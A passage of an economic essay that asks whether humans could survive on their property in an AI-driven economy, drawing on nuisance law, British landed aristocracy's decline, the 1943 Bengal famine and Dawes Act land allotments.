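In a hypothetical village of 1,000 households, each household has $4,000 a year to spare. A computing company saves $10 million a year by releasing heat that makes the village uninhabitable. If the company has a right to release the heat, the villagers would have to offer it at least $10 million a year to stop, and they can raise only $4 million. If each household has a right to a tolerable temperature, the company has to buy the consent of all 1,000 or install better cooling. It could offer each household at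 most $10,000 a year, and a single refusal would block the release. For a whole planet, bargaining would be hopeless whoever held the right, since it would involve billions of people who could each leave the paying to others.

Nuisance law, which lets people sue when a neighbor's activities seriously interfere with their use of land, covers some of this harm, but courts do not always stop the activity. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that a cement plant was a nuisance but let it keep polluting without its neighbors' consent if it paid them permanent damages.

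To keep people alive, the law would need to limit total heat, shade, pumping and pollution, based on what human bodies and crops can tolerate. Regulators would have to enforce these limits in advance, because compensation can't help people who have already died. Pollution law already does this in part. US rules, for example, limit the heat that power plants discharge into rivers. AIs would also need something to lose if they broke the limits. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties could deter AIs that own property, whereas an AI that expects its owner to shut it down anyway has little reason to fear them.

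### Bargains with better-informed partners

Salib and Goldstein expect trade between humans and AIs to benefit both sides, because each gives up something it values less than what it gets. This assumes humans understand what they are giving up. A farmer might sell her land for $10,000 to an AI that has good reason to expect it to be worth $1 million in five years.

Courts will cancel a contract obtained by fraud or threats, and sometimes one that is grossly unfair, but they seldom cancel one just because it is a poor deal. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a merchant in New Orleans bought tobacco after learning that the War of 1812 had ended, before the news became public and prices jumped. The Supreme Court said that he could not deceive the seller but had no duty to tell him the news. An AI buyer could know more than the seller in this way in almost every negotiation.

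Small losses would ruin the couple. If bad deals and hidden fees cost them 2% of their savings each year, their 4% return would fall to 2% and they would run out of money after about 56 years.

An AI fiduciary, meaning an adviser with a legal duty to put its client's interests first, could help protect each person. It would have to approve large sales, disclose conflicts of interest and pay for losses it caused through disloyalty. But it would need to be about as capable as the AIs on the other side of the sale, and its client probably couldn't tell whether it was loyal. Consumer protection law depends less on the client's judgment. Lawmakers could require waiting periods for sales of homes and farmland, make buyers disclose what they know about future values, or ban some contracts. A one-month waiting period would not help the farmer if the land's future value became obvious only after five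 years, so a duty to disclose would matter more to her.

### Thin and thick definitions

One might object that some of these cases violate property rights. George himself wrote that the state only had to "confiscate rent". And a farm that has become too hot to live on has arguably been destroyed, which would not happen if property rights were respected.

The objection is partly right, and how far it holds depends on what counts as respecting property rights. On a thin definition, others respect these rights if owners keep their titles, nobody invades or seizes their holdings, and everyone honors their contracts. A thick definition also protects owners' ability to keep using what they own and requires fair dealing.

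| Loss | Thin definition | Thick definition |
|---|---|---|
| A tax on a home exceeds what its owner can pay | allowed | violation |
| A company sells cheap new shares to insiders | allowed if its rules permit it | violation |
| Waste heat makes a farm uninhabitable | allowed | violation |
| A buyer hides what it knows about a plot's future value | allowed | violation |
| A data center outbids a tenant when her lease ends | allowed | allowed |
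| A person never owned enough to live on | allowed | allowed |

Under the thin definition, even a family that grows its food on its own land could lose its home or die of heat without anyone breaking the law. Under the thick definition, that family would be fairly safe, as would people with enough shares in companies whose dividends kept up with food prices. Tenants and people with too little property could still starve. Extending the definition to protect them would mean guaranteeing everyone a subsistence basket, which is a transfer rather than a property right.

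A thick definition also requires more of AIs. Mutual fear gives them a reason to oppose theft, broken contracts and the looting of shareholders. It gives them much less reason to support limits on heat or shade, because machines don't need to eat and can be built to run at temperatures that would kill a person. Assadi's argument therefore supports the thin definition better than the thick one, although people's survival may depend on rules that only humans need.

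## British landowners: a propertied class overtaken by industry

Britain's great landowners lost their dominance between about 1780 and 1940, mostly through markets, taxes and voluntary sales. Their decline is therefore closer to a fair test of how owners fare when property rights hold. Many other European nobles lost their estates to revolutions and land reforms, so their history can't provide that test. Beren Millidge cites the decline of landed aristocracies as a warning to anyone who expects humans to live comfortably off what they own. In his account, aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and running the political system, and within 100 to 200 years they were at best minor players.

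### Why Millidge expects owners to fall behind

His first reason is that the meaning of capital changed. Before industry, capital was mainly farmland, which gave a modest and predictable income. Factories, canals and railways were riskier, but they often paid far more and could expand much faster, and landowners did not automatically own them. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, such as digital minds and computing power, which today's owners of houses and shares may not hold.

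Landowners could in principle have sold or mortgaged their land to buy a stake in every new industry, but Millidge thinks this was hard because most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders had trouble buying into. Many industrialists borrowed a little to start one factory or mine, then used its profits to build the next, so they needed little of the landowners' money.

Landlords also could not collect most of what industry earned on their land. Suppose a field rents for £100 a year as a farm, but a mill on the site would earn £1,000 after all other costs. The landlord doesn't know this, and his neighbor would accept £110 for a similar field. The mill owner therefore pays about £110 and has about £890 left to invest. People who rented land or computers to AIs would likewise receive the market price while the AIs saved the rest, which would dilute people's share of total wealth.

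### A smaller share of a richer country

In *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870*, Broadberry and de Pleijt (2021) estimate the value of all British land, urban and rural, excluding buildings. The table compares this value with the rest of national wealth, at the prices of the time.

| Year | Land | All other wealth | Land's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £310 million | £301 million | 50.7% |
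| 1800 | £851 million | £771 million | 52.5% |
| 1850 | £1,290 million | £2,200 million | 37.0% |
| 1870 | £1,371 million | £4,262 million | 24.3% |

Between 1800 and 1870, the value of land rose 61%, even though overall prices fell. Other wealth grew 5.5-fold. Landowners as a group therefore became richer, while land's share of national wealth fell from half to a quarter.

Incomes followed the same pattern. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) finds that the real rent of land rose slowly from 1760 to the late nineteenth century, while its share of national income fell. Profits' share doubled, from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the mid-nineteenth. The return on capital rose from nearly 10% a year to more than 20%, while a buyer of farmland in 1760 could expect about 4%.

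This supports Millidge's first reason, but an aristocrat who invested passively in industry would not have earned 20%. Allen's figure includes the reward for running a business well, and interest rates were far lower. The gap between active and passive owners could be wider in an AI economy, where people might be unable to run the best businesses.

Millidge overstates how much the aristocrats owned at the start. Land made up only about half of national wealth in 1800, and the aristocrats did not own all of it. In Norfolk, Suffolk and Cambridgeshire in the 1870s, for example, 350 people owned 55% of the farmland. Humans would start with a much larger share of wealth than the aristocrats did, because they would enter an AI economy owning almost everything.

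The decline was also slow. Lawrence Stone, reviewing David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* in the London Review of Books, describes the class as still the richest aristocrats in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Other wealth had by then been outgrowing land for decades, at about 2.4% a year from 1800 to 1870, or 5.5-fold over the period. A British family had two or three generations to notice the change and move its money. At the continuous rate of 30% a year assumed for AI wealth in the earlier dilution table, the same growth would take about six years.

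### When farm rents fell

Until the 1870s, landowners' share of the economy was shrinking, but their incomes were not falling. Then railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain, and the price of wheat roughly halved by the mid-1890s. Farm rents fell by about a quarter on average. The historian F. M. L. Thompson found that some landowners lost as much as half their farm income, and the price of farmland eventually fell by almost two-thirds.

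Britain could not make more land, but importing food made its farmland less scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that AI could instead make land more expensive, which would enrich landlords and endanger their tenants. The fall in British farm rents is better evidence about owners whose assets become less scarce than about that scenario. Someone who lives on the rent from an office building might lose income in this way if AIs took over office work.

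Landowners who had something that industry needed did much better. The owner of a field usually owned the coal beneath it and could charge for every ton mined. In 1873 the Marquess of Bute, who had coal and docks in south Wales, was one of 16 people with rents above £100,000 a year. The Grosvenor family, later Dukes of Westminster, owned fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia. These families did not need to predict which factories would succeed, because they owned fixed resources that industry and growing cities had to use.

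Others went into business themselves. The Duke of Devonshire's family, the Cavendishes, gained control of the Furness Railway in northwest England and built an industrial group around it, though some of their ventures later lost a lot of money.

Smaller landowners could also protect themselves by buying ordinary investments. In *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, Rothery (2007) found that the personal wealth of families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire held up overall despite the trouble in farming, because they had moved money out of land and into safer assets. Millidge is right that it is hard to own a piece of everything new, but these families needed only enough assets whose income did not depend on the price of wheat.

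### Debt, sales and death duties

Debt made falling rents more dangerous. Suppose an estate brings in £10,000 a year and the owner owes £5,000 of that in interest and allowances to relatives. A 25% fall in rents would halve what the owner keeps, and a 50% fall would leave nothing. Many landowners had borrowed, and some suffered badly for it, but few went bankrupt.

The largest wave of sales came after the First World War. Nairn's *Landed England* cites Thompson's estimate that as much as a quarter of England changed hands within a few years. Historians disagree about how complete the sell-off was. John Beckett reports that half of large landowners in 1980 still had all or much of the core estate their families had owned a century earlier.

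A family could sell land to raise its income, not just because it was ruined. By Thompson's figures, land in the 1920s returned about 3% a year, while shares and bonds paid 7 to 8%, so selling £100,000 of land could raise a family's income from £3,000 to about £7,500. But the price of farmland rose at least sixfold after inflation between the 1930s and the 1970s. A family that sold in the 1920s missed that rise, and if it spent all of the extra income, it had nothing to make up for the loss. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people will sell land to AIs on terms that look just as good at the time.

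Death duties gave heirs another reason to sell. The top rate was 8% in 1894, 20% by 1910, 40% in 1920 and 80% after the Second World War. If a family pays 40% of its fortune every 25 years, the fortune has to grow by about 2% a year after spending to stay the same size. At 80%, it has to grow by 6.6%. Few families could do that with farmland, so many put their wealth in trusts or gave it away before they died.

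### What peers left when they died

In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) investigated which of these causes mattered most, using official records of how much 3,074 hereditary peers owned at death. The farming depression had no visible effect on peers' average wealth. The decline began among peers who inherited their titles shortly after the First World War, and they found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had already moved money out of land by the middle of the nineteenth century. The records don't list each peer's assets, so this is a plausible guess.

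Taxes seem to have done more damage. Bond and Morton compared peers who inherited before and after the top rate of death duties doubled in 1920, and found that average wealth at death was nearly £10 million lower in the later group, in 2018 money. However, the effect of death duties is hard to separate from other changes that made Britain more equal. In *Where Is the Middle Class*, Cummins (2021) finds that the richest 1% of English people held 73% of wealth in the 1890s and 20% a century later. Industrialists' heirs lost ground as well.

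Bond and Morton found that peers' wealth in real terms rose and fell almost in proportion to the fortunes of the richest 1%. Relative to national income per head, however, peers' wealth fell faster than that of the rest of the rich. Landed families may therefore have had some special weakness, but much of their decline came from being rich when governments taxed the rich heavily.

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier article by Bond and Morton, shows that governments gave new peerages to businessmen who were much richer than the old landed families. Their money hid part of the decline between the wars. Using peers to measure how landowners coped with industry is therefore a little like measuring how humans cope with AI after counting some of the richest AIs as human.

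### Bread and servants

Peers lost much of their wealth but remained far from poor. In The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, Bond and Morton put their average wealth at over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century and about £5 million after the decline. The median peer in their records was a millionaire, in 2018 money, in every period. The campaigning website Who Owns England (2017) counted 24 dukes outside the royal family, all extremely wealthy, who together owned about a million acres, roughly a sixtieth of the United Kingdom.

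These figures are less informative about the poorest families. Dukes are the highest rank, and Bond and Morton could not find records for almost a quarter of the peers who died. Some of those peers held their wealth in trusts or abroad, but others may have left too little to record. Cannadine describes landed families that became ordinary professionals, and a few that ended up with almost nothing.

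Relative decline hurt landowners most when they hired people. According to Allen, real wages rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900. If servants' pay kept pace, a landowner whose real income had not changed could hire fewer than half as many servants in 1900 as in 1840. That landowner could still easily afford bread, and even one whose rents had halved since the 1870s could buy about as much wheat as before, because the price of wheat had halved too.

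Someone with a shrinking share of wealth can therefore keep buying whatever is getting cheaper, but has to give up things whose price rises with other people's incomes. British aristocrats could keep buying food, which was getting cheaper, but had to give up servants, whose wages rose with other incomes. If AIs bid for farmland and energy, food prices could also start rising with the incomes of others. The aristocrats never faced such a rise in food prices while their share of wealth was shrinking, so their comfort is weak evidence that people in that position could always afford to eat.

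### Advantages that most people would lack

British landowners also started with a very large margin. In 1873 about 2,500 people received at least £3,000 a year in rent, while a farm laborer earned roughly £40. A landowner with £3,000 could have lost 98% of it and still had more than the laborer. Farm rents fell by a quarter on average, and a fall of that size would leave the couple with $400,000 in savings just enough for their basket.

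Most people have less than the couple. Cummins finds that from 1892 to 1992, the median English person consistently died with almost nothing. These people lived through the upheaval mainly by working, and from the mid-nineteenth century their wages rose along with productivity. We can't infer from their experience how people without property would manage if nobody needed their labor.

Aristocrats could work too. Their estates often passed whole to the eldest son, leaving younger sons to find careers in the army, the church or the law. Without those careers, each family would have had to support all its children from the estate or divide it among them. Landed families could also marry into newly rich ones. The 9th Duke of Marlborough, who inherited a heavily indebted estate, avoided financial ruin by marrying Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railroad heiress.

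### What Barnett and Kulveit make of the case

In his reply to Millidge, Matthew Barnett agrees with most of the argument but doubts that a peaceful decline would be bad. He points out that aristocrats were individuals with different interests. Holding back industry might have kept their class in charge for a few more decades, but many of them gained from industry, and some became industrialists. Barnett thinks people could also benefit individually from AI, come to regard some AIs as people who deserve a share of the future, and perhaps upload themselves and join them. He admits that this view is extremely unpopular.

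The British evidence supports his view that people can live well with a smaller share. It is less helpful on how they would adapt, because a duke's son could learn to run a railway, but a person could not learn to do an AI's job as cheaply as an AI, and uploading may never work. Another reader objected that whoever ends up in control will approve of the outcome, and asked whether AIs would care about humans. For survival, whether AIs care matters mainly to people who would depend on transfers.

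Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, uses the aristocracy to question whether those transfers would last. He was replying to Patel's proposal that governments tax AIs to pay for a basic income. The proposal would require humans to keep a great deal of influence over the state, but Kulveit says that groups which lost all their economic power and kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent. Governments now have a reason to look after people because they depend on people's work, and full automation would remove that reason.

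The order of events in Britain fits his argument fairly well. Land's share of wealth fell first. In 1909 the House of Lords, where the hereditary peers sat, rejected a budget that raised taxes on the rich, and in 1911 Parliament removed the Lords' power to block tax laws. The steepest death duties came later. The smaller share did landowners little direct harm, but it may have left them less able to resist taxes that reduced their absolute wealth.

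But the peers never lost all their economic power, and they were a few hundred families facing millions of new voters. Humans would still have the votes in an AI economy unless they extended them to AIs or lost real control of their governments. If either happened, ordinary savers could not absorb the losses that the peers did. A single 40% levy would cut the couple's savings to $240,000, which at 4% pays $9,600 a year, too little to buy their basket.

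## Famines: starvation while property law was upheld

British aristocrats never went hungry as their share of national wealth fell, partly because food was getting cheaper. In Bengal, then a province of British India, the price of rice rose more than fivefold between December 1941 and May 1943. The famine that followed killed between 1.5 and 3 million people, some of whom died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was protecting. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen explained how this could happen without anyone breaking the law.

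### What a person can lawfully command

Sen starts from what a person owns, including her ability to work. Depending on what she owns, she can grow food, sell something, earn a wage or qualify for a state benefit. Her entitlement is the range of goods she could obtain in these lawful ways. If she can't obtain enough food in these ways, she starves unless someone gives her charity or she steals.

This can happen because she loses what she owns, as when a drought kills a herder's animals. It can also happen while she keeps everything, because the thing she sells no longer buys enough. For someone who sells one thing and buys food with the money, the rule is

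**food she can get = amount sold × its price ÷ price of food**

A laborer lives by selling his work, so he risks going hungry if he finds fewer days of work, if wages fall, or if rice gets more expensive. A peasant who eats the rice he grows doesn't depend on its price, but he goes hungry if his crop fails, even in a year when the country has plenty of food.

Two men who own the same things can therefore fare very differently. A landless laborer and a landless sharecropper both have only their labor, but the laborer is usually paid in money, while the sharecropper keeps part of the crop he grows on a landlord's field. When the price of rice soars, the sharecropper can still eat his share, which gives him much of the protection of an in-kind holding.

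Sen thought most recent famines had happened in orderly societies, where the law protected owners of food against the hungry. He wrote that deaths from starvation can reflect "legality with a vengeance". He admitted that his approach fits badly where people starve because of looting.

### A day's wage in rice

Sen compared the wages of unskilled male laborers with local rice prices, using records from a farm and a dairy near Bolpur, in western Bengal. A seer is a little less than a kilogram.

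| | December 1941 | May 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | Rs 0.37 | Rs 0.50 |
| Price of a seer of rice | Rs 0.14 | Rs 0.78 |
| Rice that a day's wage bought | 2.5 kg | 0.6 kg |

The laborer's daily wage had risen by 35%, but it now bought only 600 grams of rice, a quarter as much as before. That much rice contains about 2,100 kilocalories, so a man who had been able to feed a family of four could now feed only himself, and only on days when he found work.

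Other people who sold goods or services to buy rice fared about as badly. A day's catch of fish that would buy 2.5 kg of rice in December 1941 would buy only 0.7 kg in May 1943. The same amount of milk bought 21% as much rice as before, and a haircut 18%. Hungry villagers gave up fish, milk and haircuts to buy rice, which ruined the fishermen, milk sellers and barbers.

Sen traces the rise in rice prices partly to the war. After Japan conquered neighboring Burma in 1942, Bengal became a base for the fight against Japan. The government spent heavily on military construction and paid for much of it by printing money. Soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend. In and around Calcutta, employers and the government supplied food at controlled prices to more than a million workers and their families. Most farm laborers got neither the higher pay nor the cheap food. Sen calls the result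 a "boom famine" because some people starved while others' incomes were growing.

The main rice crop, harvested at the end of 1942, was 17% smaller than the average of the previous four crops. Farmers and traders who expected prices to keep rising held rice back from the market. This made financial sense because the price had more than doubled in a year, while a trader could borrow in Calcutta at about 7% interest. Keeping one's own rice off the market is an ordinary use of property, although wartime rules limited how much traders could store.

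### Who went hungry

Hunger was closely related to people's occupations. The Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal* (1945) estimated that the famine seriously affected about 6 million people, a tenth of the population, all among the rural poor. Well-to-do people and Calcutta's industrial workers did not go short of food.

Sen uses two surveys. Statisticians led by P. C. Mahalanobis visited 386 villages and recorded each family's occupation before and after the famine. A smaller study covered five villages in Faridpur, a badly hit district in eastern Bengal, and also counted families wiped out in 1943.

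| Occupation before the famine | Became destitute, 386 villages | Became destitute, Faridpur | Wiped out, Faridpur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% | – | – |
| Farm labor | 4.6% | 52% | 40% |
| Crafts | 3.8% | 35% | 10% |
| Peasants and sharecroppers | 1.3% | 18% | 6% |

The rates in the larger survey are much lower, probably because it could cover only families that still existed in 1944. But in both surveys laborers did far worse than peasants and sharecroppers, as Sen's approach predicts. Neither survey separates sharecroppers from peasants with their own land, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from owning land and how much from being paid in rice.

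The Commission estimated that about 1.5 million people died. Sen raised this to around 3 million, mainly by counting excess deaths until 1946 instead of June 1944. Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* gives a range of two to three million.

Starvation was at its worst around September and October 1943, but the death rate peaked in December, when Bengal brought in its largest harvest ever. By then malaria and cholera were killing people weakened by hunger, and smallpox followed in the spring. These diseases could also spread to families with plenty of rice, so having enough food did not fully protect them from the famine.

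### Selling land to eat

Many small owners survived by selling what they had. Suppose a man with a small plot worked for wages and needed 2 kg of rice a day for his family. At Bolpur's prices, this cost Rs 0.30 in December 1941, which his wage covered. In May 1943 it cost Rs 1.67, leaving him Rs 1.17 short a day even if he worked every day. Selling land worth Rs 175 would have covered the gap for five months, almost until the winter harvest, but in later years the family would have had less land and depended more on wages.

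Selling land also bought much less food than before. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, cites surveyors who found that rice land cost Rs 150 to 200 in 1939. In 1943 the average in Tangail, in eastern Bengal, was still only Rs 175. At Calcutta wholesale prices, Rs 175 would have bought about 900 kg of rice in December 1941 but only 210 kg in May 1943. If land sold for the same price on both dates, a family would have had to sell more than four times as much of it in May 1943 to buy the same amount of rice.

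People made 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and 23% of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land. The sales were legally voluntary and made at the market price, so courts had no reason to undo them.

Such sales had been weakening small farmers for years. An 1885 law confirmed many tenants' right to sell their holdings, which let them borrow against the land but also meant they could lose it. During the Depression of the 1930s, crop prices collapsed, and indebted families mortgaged their holdings and then sold them. Paul (2024), in *1930-1943*, reports that registered sales almost doubled toward the end of the decade, while land prices halved. Nearly 70% of recorded buyers were tenant farmers, so much of the land passed from poorer peasants to richer ones. Many of the sellers became sharecroppers or laborers.

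Paul finds that the famine tended to be worse in districts where more land had changed hands in the 1930s, especially where sharecroppers had also clashed with landlords. In Tippera and Noakhali, two severely hit eastern districts, more than 30% of holdings had changed hands. This fits the idea that families who sold land in one crisis had less protection in the next. But he measures the famine's severity on a rough four-point scale, and poverty could have caused both the sales and the hunger.

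### Was there enough rice?

Sen estimated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. After he allowed for wheat imports and population growth, food per person was still about 9% higher than in 1941. He concluded that a general food shortage could not explain the famine.

Critics doubt both Sen's figures and his explanation. In *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, the economist Peter Bowbrick asks how good wages for a few hundred thousand factory workers could raise the price of grain fourfold or more for 60 million people. The objection is serious because people can eat only so much rice. If the protected workers and their families numbered 4 million and each ate a quarter more, Bengal's total consumption would have risen by less than 2%.

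Hoarding could account for the rest, but Ó Gráda finds little sign of it. In June 1943 the government sent 30,000 temporary workers to look for hidden rice in the countryside, and in August officials searched Calcutta and its twin city, Howrah. The searches found stocks of about 300,000 tons in the districts but almost no surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for profiteering and hoarding in July, only 43 concerned rice. If traders had been holding huge stocks, prices should have fallen further when they sold them in early 1944.

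Other evidence points to a real shortage. A fungus had damaged the rice crop in western Bengal, and official figures may understate the damage. Some rice growers were in trouble too, and the proportion of cultivators in debt rose from 35% to 62% between 1943 and 1944. Sen notes that many peasants had sold too much rice after the harvest and had to buy some back at a far higher price, which may explain part of the increase.

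Ó Gráda concludes that food was short, though nobody can say precisely by how much. One leading merchant at the time estimated the deficit at a million tons, about a ninth of a normal year's output. The official crop statistics were too poor for either side to settle the matter with them.

Even a modest shortage could have killed a great many people, because the market didn't share it out equally. Suppose everyone has been eating the same amount and supply falls by 5%. Nobody starves if everyone cuts back equally, but if the richest nine-tenths keep eating as before, the poorest tenth lose half their food. Markets tend to divide a shortage the second way, because prices rise until the people with the least money have to buy less. Rice growers, sheltered city workers and the rich didn't need to cut back much.

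If the critics are right, the Bengal famine is poor evidence that a boom can starve people when there is as much food as usual. It is still good evidence that when a necessity is scarce, ordinary buying and selling can leave the poor without it.

### Seized boats and closed borders

Bengal is also an imperfect example of famine under respected property rights, because the government took property. In 1942 it feared a Japanese invasion, so along much of the coast officials requisitioned or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. They removed about 40,000 tons of rice from coastal districts, and in December they seized rice from mills and warehouses around Calcutta.

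The rice the government took from the coast was less than half a percent of a normal year's crop. Taking the boats mattered more, because fishermen and boatmen needed them to earn a living. Fishing families had the highest rate of destitution in the large survey, but the boat seizures make them a bad example of people ruined by prices alone. Farm laborers and barbers are better examples, since most of them lost nothing to the government.

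Restrictions on trade did more widespread harm. From 1942 Indian provinces banned rice exports, and by the end of that year rice cost more than twice as much in Bengal as in neighboring Orissa. Traders would normally have brought rice into Bengal until the gap narrowed. The central government allowed free trade across eastern India in May 1943 but ended it in July.

But open markets can also move food away from hungry people. Sen notes that Ireland exported large quantities of food to England during the famine of the 1840s, and that some food left the Ethiopian province of Wollo during the famine of 1973. People there had lost their crops and had little to trade for food, so merchants could earn more by selling it elsewhere.

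Ministers in London could have made up much of Bengal's shortfall, but ships were scarce and the war came first. In July 1943 the war cabinet offered only 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and a token 50,000 tons of wheat from Australia, and in September it declined to divert ships to bring more grain before the next Indian harvest. Ó Gráda blames the famine chiefly on this lack of political will. That doesn't mean property and markets were harmless, since relief was needed only because so many people could no longer afford food.

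### If the other buyers are AIs

Laborers in Bengal were outbid for food by people with more money, and tenants in an AI economy could similarly be outbid for the land that feeds them. The tenants' position might be worse in one respect, because Bengali wages rose, though too slowly, whereas full automation could cut wages while AI demand pushed up rents. The poor would then face both a collapse in income like Wollo's and a rise in prices like Bengal's.

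Food prices would probably rise more slowly in an AI economy than they did at Bolpur, where rice became 5.6 times as expensive in 17 months. At 10% a year, the same increase would take 18 years, which would give people time to buy land and governments time to act. If AI systems multiplied as fast as some of the growth models imply, they might have much less time.

A slower rise in food prices could also last longer. In Bengal a good harvest brought rice prices down, and employers still needed laborers to gather it. By December 1943 a day's wage at Bolpur bought 79% as much rice as it had two years earlier. If machines had taken the jobs and solar farms had replaced the fields, one good harvest would not bring back the jobs or the farmland.

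If the price of the basket for the couple with $400,000 rose 5.6-fold, from $12,000 to about $67,000 a year, their savings would last about seven years at a 4% return. They could easily get through a crisis as short as Bengal's, but a permanent increase would eventually ruin them.

In Bengal, hungry families all sold land at once, and it lost most of its value measured in rice. In an AI economy, demand from AIs would instead raise prices and tempt small owners to sell. People whose wealth was in things AIs did not want, such as a house in a declining town, might still have to sell cheaply to eat.

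AIs would compete for the land, water and energy used to grow rice but not for the rice itself, so people could respond by growing more on the remaining land. But Bowbrick's objection to Sen would be much weaker when applied to AIs, because the well-fed workers of Calcutta soon had all the rice they could eat, while AIs' demand for land and energy might keep growing.

Relief would be easier to pay for in a rich AI economy than in wartime Bengal. Sen attributes the absence of famine in rich countries less to high average incomes than to social security, which gives people without work a claim on food. He has also argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, where newspapers report hunger and voters can punish a government that ignores it. Ó Gráda cites research on Indian states that supports this. In Bengal, however, the press worked under wartime censorship, and the decision about ships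 was made in London.

Money alone might not be enough, however. The governor of Bengal told his superiors that he had not applied the official famine code because he lacked the food to provide its rations. Handing out cash instead would mostly have raised the price of rice further, unless better-off people ate less or more grain arrived. If AIs were using too much of the world's farmland, there would be nowhere to import food from. A government would have to make the AIs use less land, for example by taxing them to pay for the relief, which would lower their bids for land as people's bids rose.

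## Land allotment, public funds and proposals to protect human holdings

Families in Bengal sold land to get through one crisis and had less protection in the next. To prevent such sales before AIs become the buyers, Korinek and Stiglitz would have the law stop people from transferring land and other fixed resources to AIs. People could then keep consuming what they already own, whatever its market price. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI.

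Human impatience and the higher returns AIs can earn could both tempt people very strongly to sell their land. Suppose a plot yields food worth $400 a year. A human owner who wants an 8% return values it at $5,000, while an AI content with 1% would pay up to $40,000. Even an AI that also wanted 8% would pay up to $50,000 if it could earn $4,000 a year from the plot.

Selling to that AI would be reasonable, since $50,000 invested at 8% pays $4,000 a year, ten times what the food is worth. The seller gets into trouble only if she spends the money or if food prices later outgrow her return. A ban would therefore cost careful owners a lot of money to protect others from ruin. It would also have to cover long leases, since an owner who leases out her farm for 99 years and takes the rent in advance has effectively sold it.

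People with no land would gain nothing from a ban. Korinek and Stiglitz's alternatives could help them, because a government could give everyone either a permanent right to use a flow of energy or an income that rises with resource prices.

### When the United States banned land sales

The United States once tried a ban of this kind on Native American reservations. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the government divided tribal land into individual holdings called allotments. A head of household received 160 acres and a single adult 80, or twice as much if the land was fit only for grazing (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, 2020). The government held the legal title in trust, normally for 25 years. During that time the owner could use the land but not sell it, and states could not tax it.

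Native American land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. Cleary's *Fractionation or Consolidation?* gives the two largest parts of this 90-million-acre loss, which add up to slightly less than the total, probably because of rounding.

| How the land left Native ownership | Acres | Did this respect property rights? |
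|---|---|---|
| The government opened "surplus" land to settlers | about 60 million | No |
| Owners lost allotments after the limits on sale ended | about 27 million | Sometimes |

The "surplus" was the land left after each person had received an allotment, and it often included the most productive land. At first the law required tribes to approve its transfer, but they could rarely refuse. After 1903 the government no longer needed their approval. These transfers made up two-thirds of the loss, so that share is no evidence of whether owners would choose to sell.

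The figure of 27 million acres is more informative, but it combines voluntary sales, fraudulent sales and forced sales for unpaid taxes and debts. From 1902 heirs could sell inherited land if the Secretary of the Interior approved, and the *Report of the Commissioner of Indian Affairs* notes that the land then became taxable. From 1906 the Secretary could also end the trust early for owners he considered "competent" by issuing a fee patent, a document that gave them full title.

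The best evidence of the temptation to sell comes from the first two years of this policy, when officials approved almost every application for a fee patent. *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025) reports that 60% of recipients had lost their land by 1908. Most of them had asked for full title, and many presumably wanted it in order to sell, so the figure probably overstates the share of all owners who would have sold. It also includes victims of fraud. At the Otoe Agency in Oklahoma, for example, two officials and a land dealer got two dozen people to apply, vouched for their competence and charged them for the paperwork.

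Between 1906 and 1920 the government issued more than 32,000 fee patents, about 10,000 of them without the owner's consent. In 1917 it decided to issue them automatically to anyone it classed as having half Native ancestry or less. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman who had not wanted her patent, said, "We didn’t have the money so had to sell our land." Other owners mortgaged their land to pay the new taxes and lost it when they fell behind on their loans.

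Courts eventually ruled that this violated property rights. In 1912 the Supreme Court held that freedom from tax during the trust period was a right that Congress could not take away. Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe, Morris Antelope, Philip Wildshoe and Anasta Smo, refused their patents and would not pay the tax. An appeals court sided with them in 1923. But the Indian Office, which managed the trust, made it hard for anyone else to benefit. Its commissioner argued that people who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land had given up their rights.

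The loss was lawful if an owner asked for full title and sold at a fair price, or later lost the land over a genuine debt, but not if the owner lost it to taxes after a forced patent. Forced patents probably explain only a small part of the total, though. At the average size of about 130 acres, they covered 1.3 million of the 27 million acres, or 5%.

Allotment is an imperfect test of Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal because the government that imposed the ban also wanted the land for settlers. But it shows that a ban can fail even if owners never vote to repeal it. Many Native Americans were not US citizens until 1924 and had little influence over the officials who ended their protection. Humans who lost control of their governments could be in a similar position.

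The ban was more durable after the government stopped undermining it. In 1934 Congress ended allotment and extended the trust indefinitely. Roughly ten million acres of individual allotments are still in trust, according to *Tribal Land Corporations*.

### What owners gave up

Keeping land in trust did not guarantee a living. *Indians in America*, a 1934 newspaper report, described 20 million of the remaining acres as desert or semi-desert. Salem Press' *A New Deal for American Indians* reprints a 1934 report by John Collier, the commissioner who ended allotment. Collier wrote that leasing had turned thousands of owners into petty landlords who could not support themselves when their rents vanished. A right to the rent from a resource protects people when the resource becomes expensive, but it can leave them poor if the resource becomes cheap while the other goods they need do not.

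Owners also can't mortgage trust land, so they find it hard to borrow for a house, a well or a tractor. Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to compare trust plots with neighboring ones whose owners had full title. Plots with full title were 13% more likely to be developed and had 35% more land under cultivation. In an earlier version of the study, they roughly estimated that full title raises the value of an acre by $4,000 to $15,000.

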